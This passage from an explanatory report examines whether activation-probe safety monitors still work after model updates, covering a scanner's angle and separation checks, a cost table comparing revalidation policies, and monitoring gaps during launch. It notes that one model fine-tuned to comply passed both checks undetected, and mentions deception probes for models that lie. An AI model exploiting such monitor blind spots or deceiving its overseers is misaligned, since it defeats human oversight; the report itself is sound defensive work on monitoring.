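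A further check compares the model's directions with those of a clean version. The model passes if the angle between them is at most about 37 degrees and the separation changes by at most 20 per cent. Messenger reports that this catches one of the two altered models that had passed the earlier check, a version of Gemma 2 9B. However, that model was within both limits at the layer the scanner selected and exceeded the angle limit only at some other layers. The other model, which its developer had fine-tuned to comply, passed both checks because its directions had barely changed.

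The limit on the angle could also cause false alarms. Tsatsos found that the safety direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in ordinary successor models, so a legitimate update could come close to exceeding the limit.

The scanner can't replace testing the old probe on the new model. It looks for the best direction in the new model, so it could find a large separation even if that direction differed so much from the old model's that the old probe no longer worked. A small separation doesn't prove that a probe will fail. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B had a separation of only 0.7, but the probe that Tsatsos trained on the same model had an AUROC of 0.908, equivalent to a separation of about 1.9. The two studies used different prompts and token positions. Messenger recommends using the scanner as a first screen, then testing the model's behaviour.

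### Comparing policies

The company can revalidate its tools after every update, revalidate only after the riskier kinds, translate the probe and test it on a small sample, or trust it without a test. The choice depends on the loss from an undetected failure. In a hypothetical year, the company quantizes its models 12 times, fine-tunes them six times and replaces them twice with models trained from scratch. The probability of failure is 2 per cent for each quantization, 43 per cent for each fine-tuning and 100 per cent for each replacement, so the company can expect 4.82 failures. A full check costs one unit and finds every failure, and repairs are free. Translation with a spot check costs 0.3 units and catches or repairs 80 per cent of failures.

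| Policy | Total cost if an undetected failure costs 10 units | Total cost if it costs 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Full check after every update | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Full check except after quantization | 10.4 | 32.0 |
| Translation and a spot check after every update | 15.6 | 102.4 |
| Trust without a check | 48.2 | 482.0 |
| Spot check after quantization, full check otherwise | 12.1 | 16.4 |

When a failure costs 10 units, skipping the check after quantization has the lowest cost. At 100 units, skipping it costs more than checking everything, and a combination of spot checks and full checks costs the least. Trusting the probe costs the most in both cases, mainly because the probe fails on every model trained from scratch and often fails after fine-tuning.

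The ranking is reliable only if the assumed probabilities are accurate. Duan measured them on two models, and the company's own updates may behave differently. A policy based on the type of update should therefore include an occasional full check after quantization so the team can correct its estimate. The team should also reset the threshold after every update. Coverage measures such as Lee and Kondor's in-span fraction can help the team decide which translated probes to test first.

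Checking every model can also delay protection. Suppose the company launches B immediately but keeps the monitor off during a five-day test. With 100 harmful requests a day, 500 go unmonitored. If B is a fine-tuned version of A and the copied probe's recall has fallen from 80 to 40 per cent, the probe would still have caught 200 of them. The company can run the copied probe while it tests, as long as nobody treats a lack of flags as evidence that B is safe.

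If the company trained B from scratch, it can fill this gap with a text classifier but not with the old probe. By the figures in Anthropic's comparison, a system with two text classifiers needs roughly 8 per cent of the compute used to run the model, while one with a probe needs about 1 per cent. The extra compute may be acceptable for a week or two, while the team fits a new probe and sets its threshold.

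Postponing B's launch avoids the gap but keeps users on A longer, which is less safe if B refuses harmful requests more reliably. For a deception probe, the wait could last months, because the team first has to collect examples of B lying spontaneously. Until then, the company can record the translated probe's flags for people to review, without letting the probe block answers on its own.
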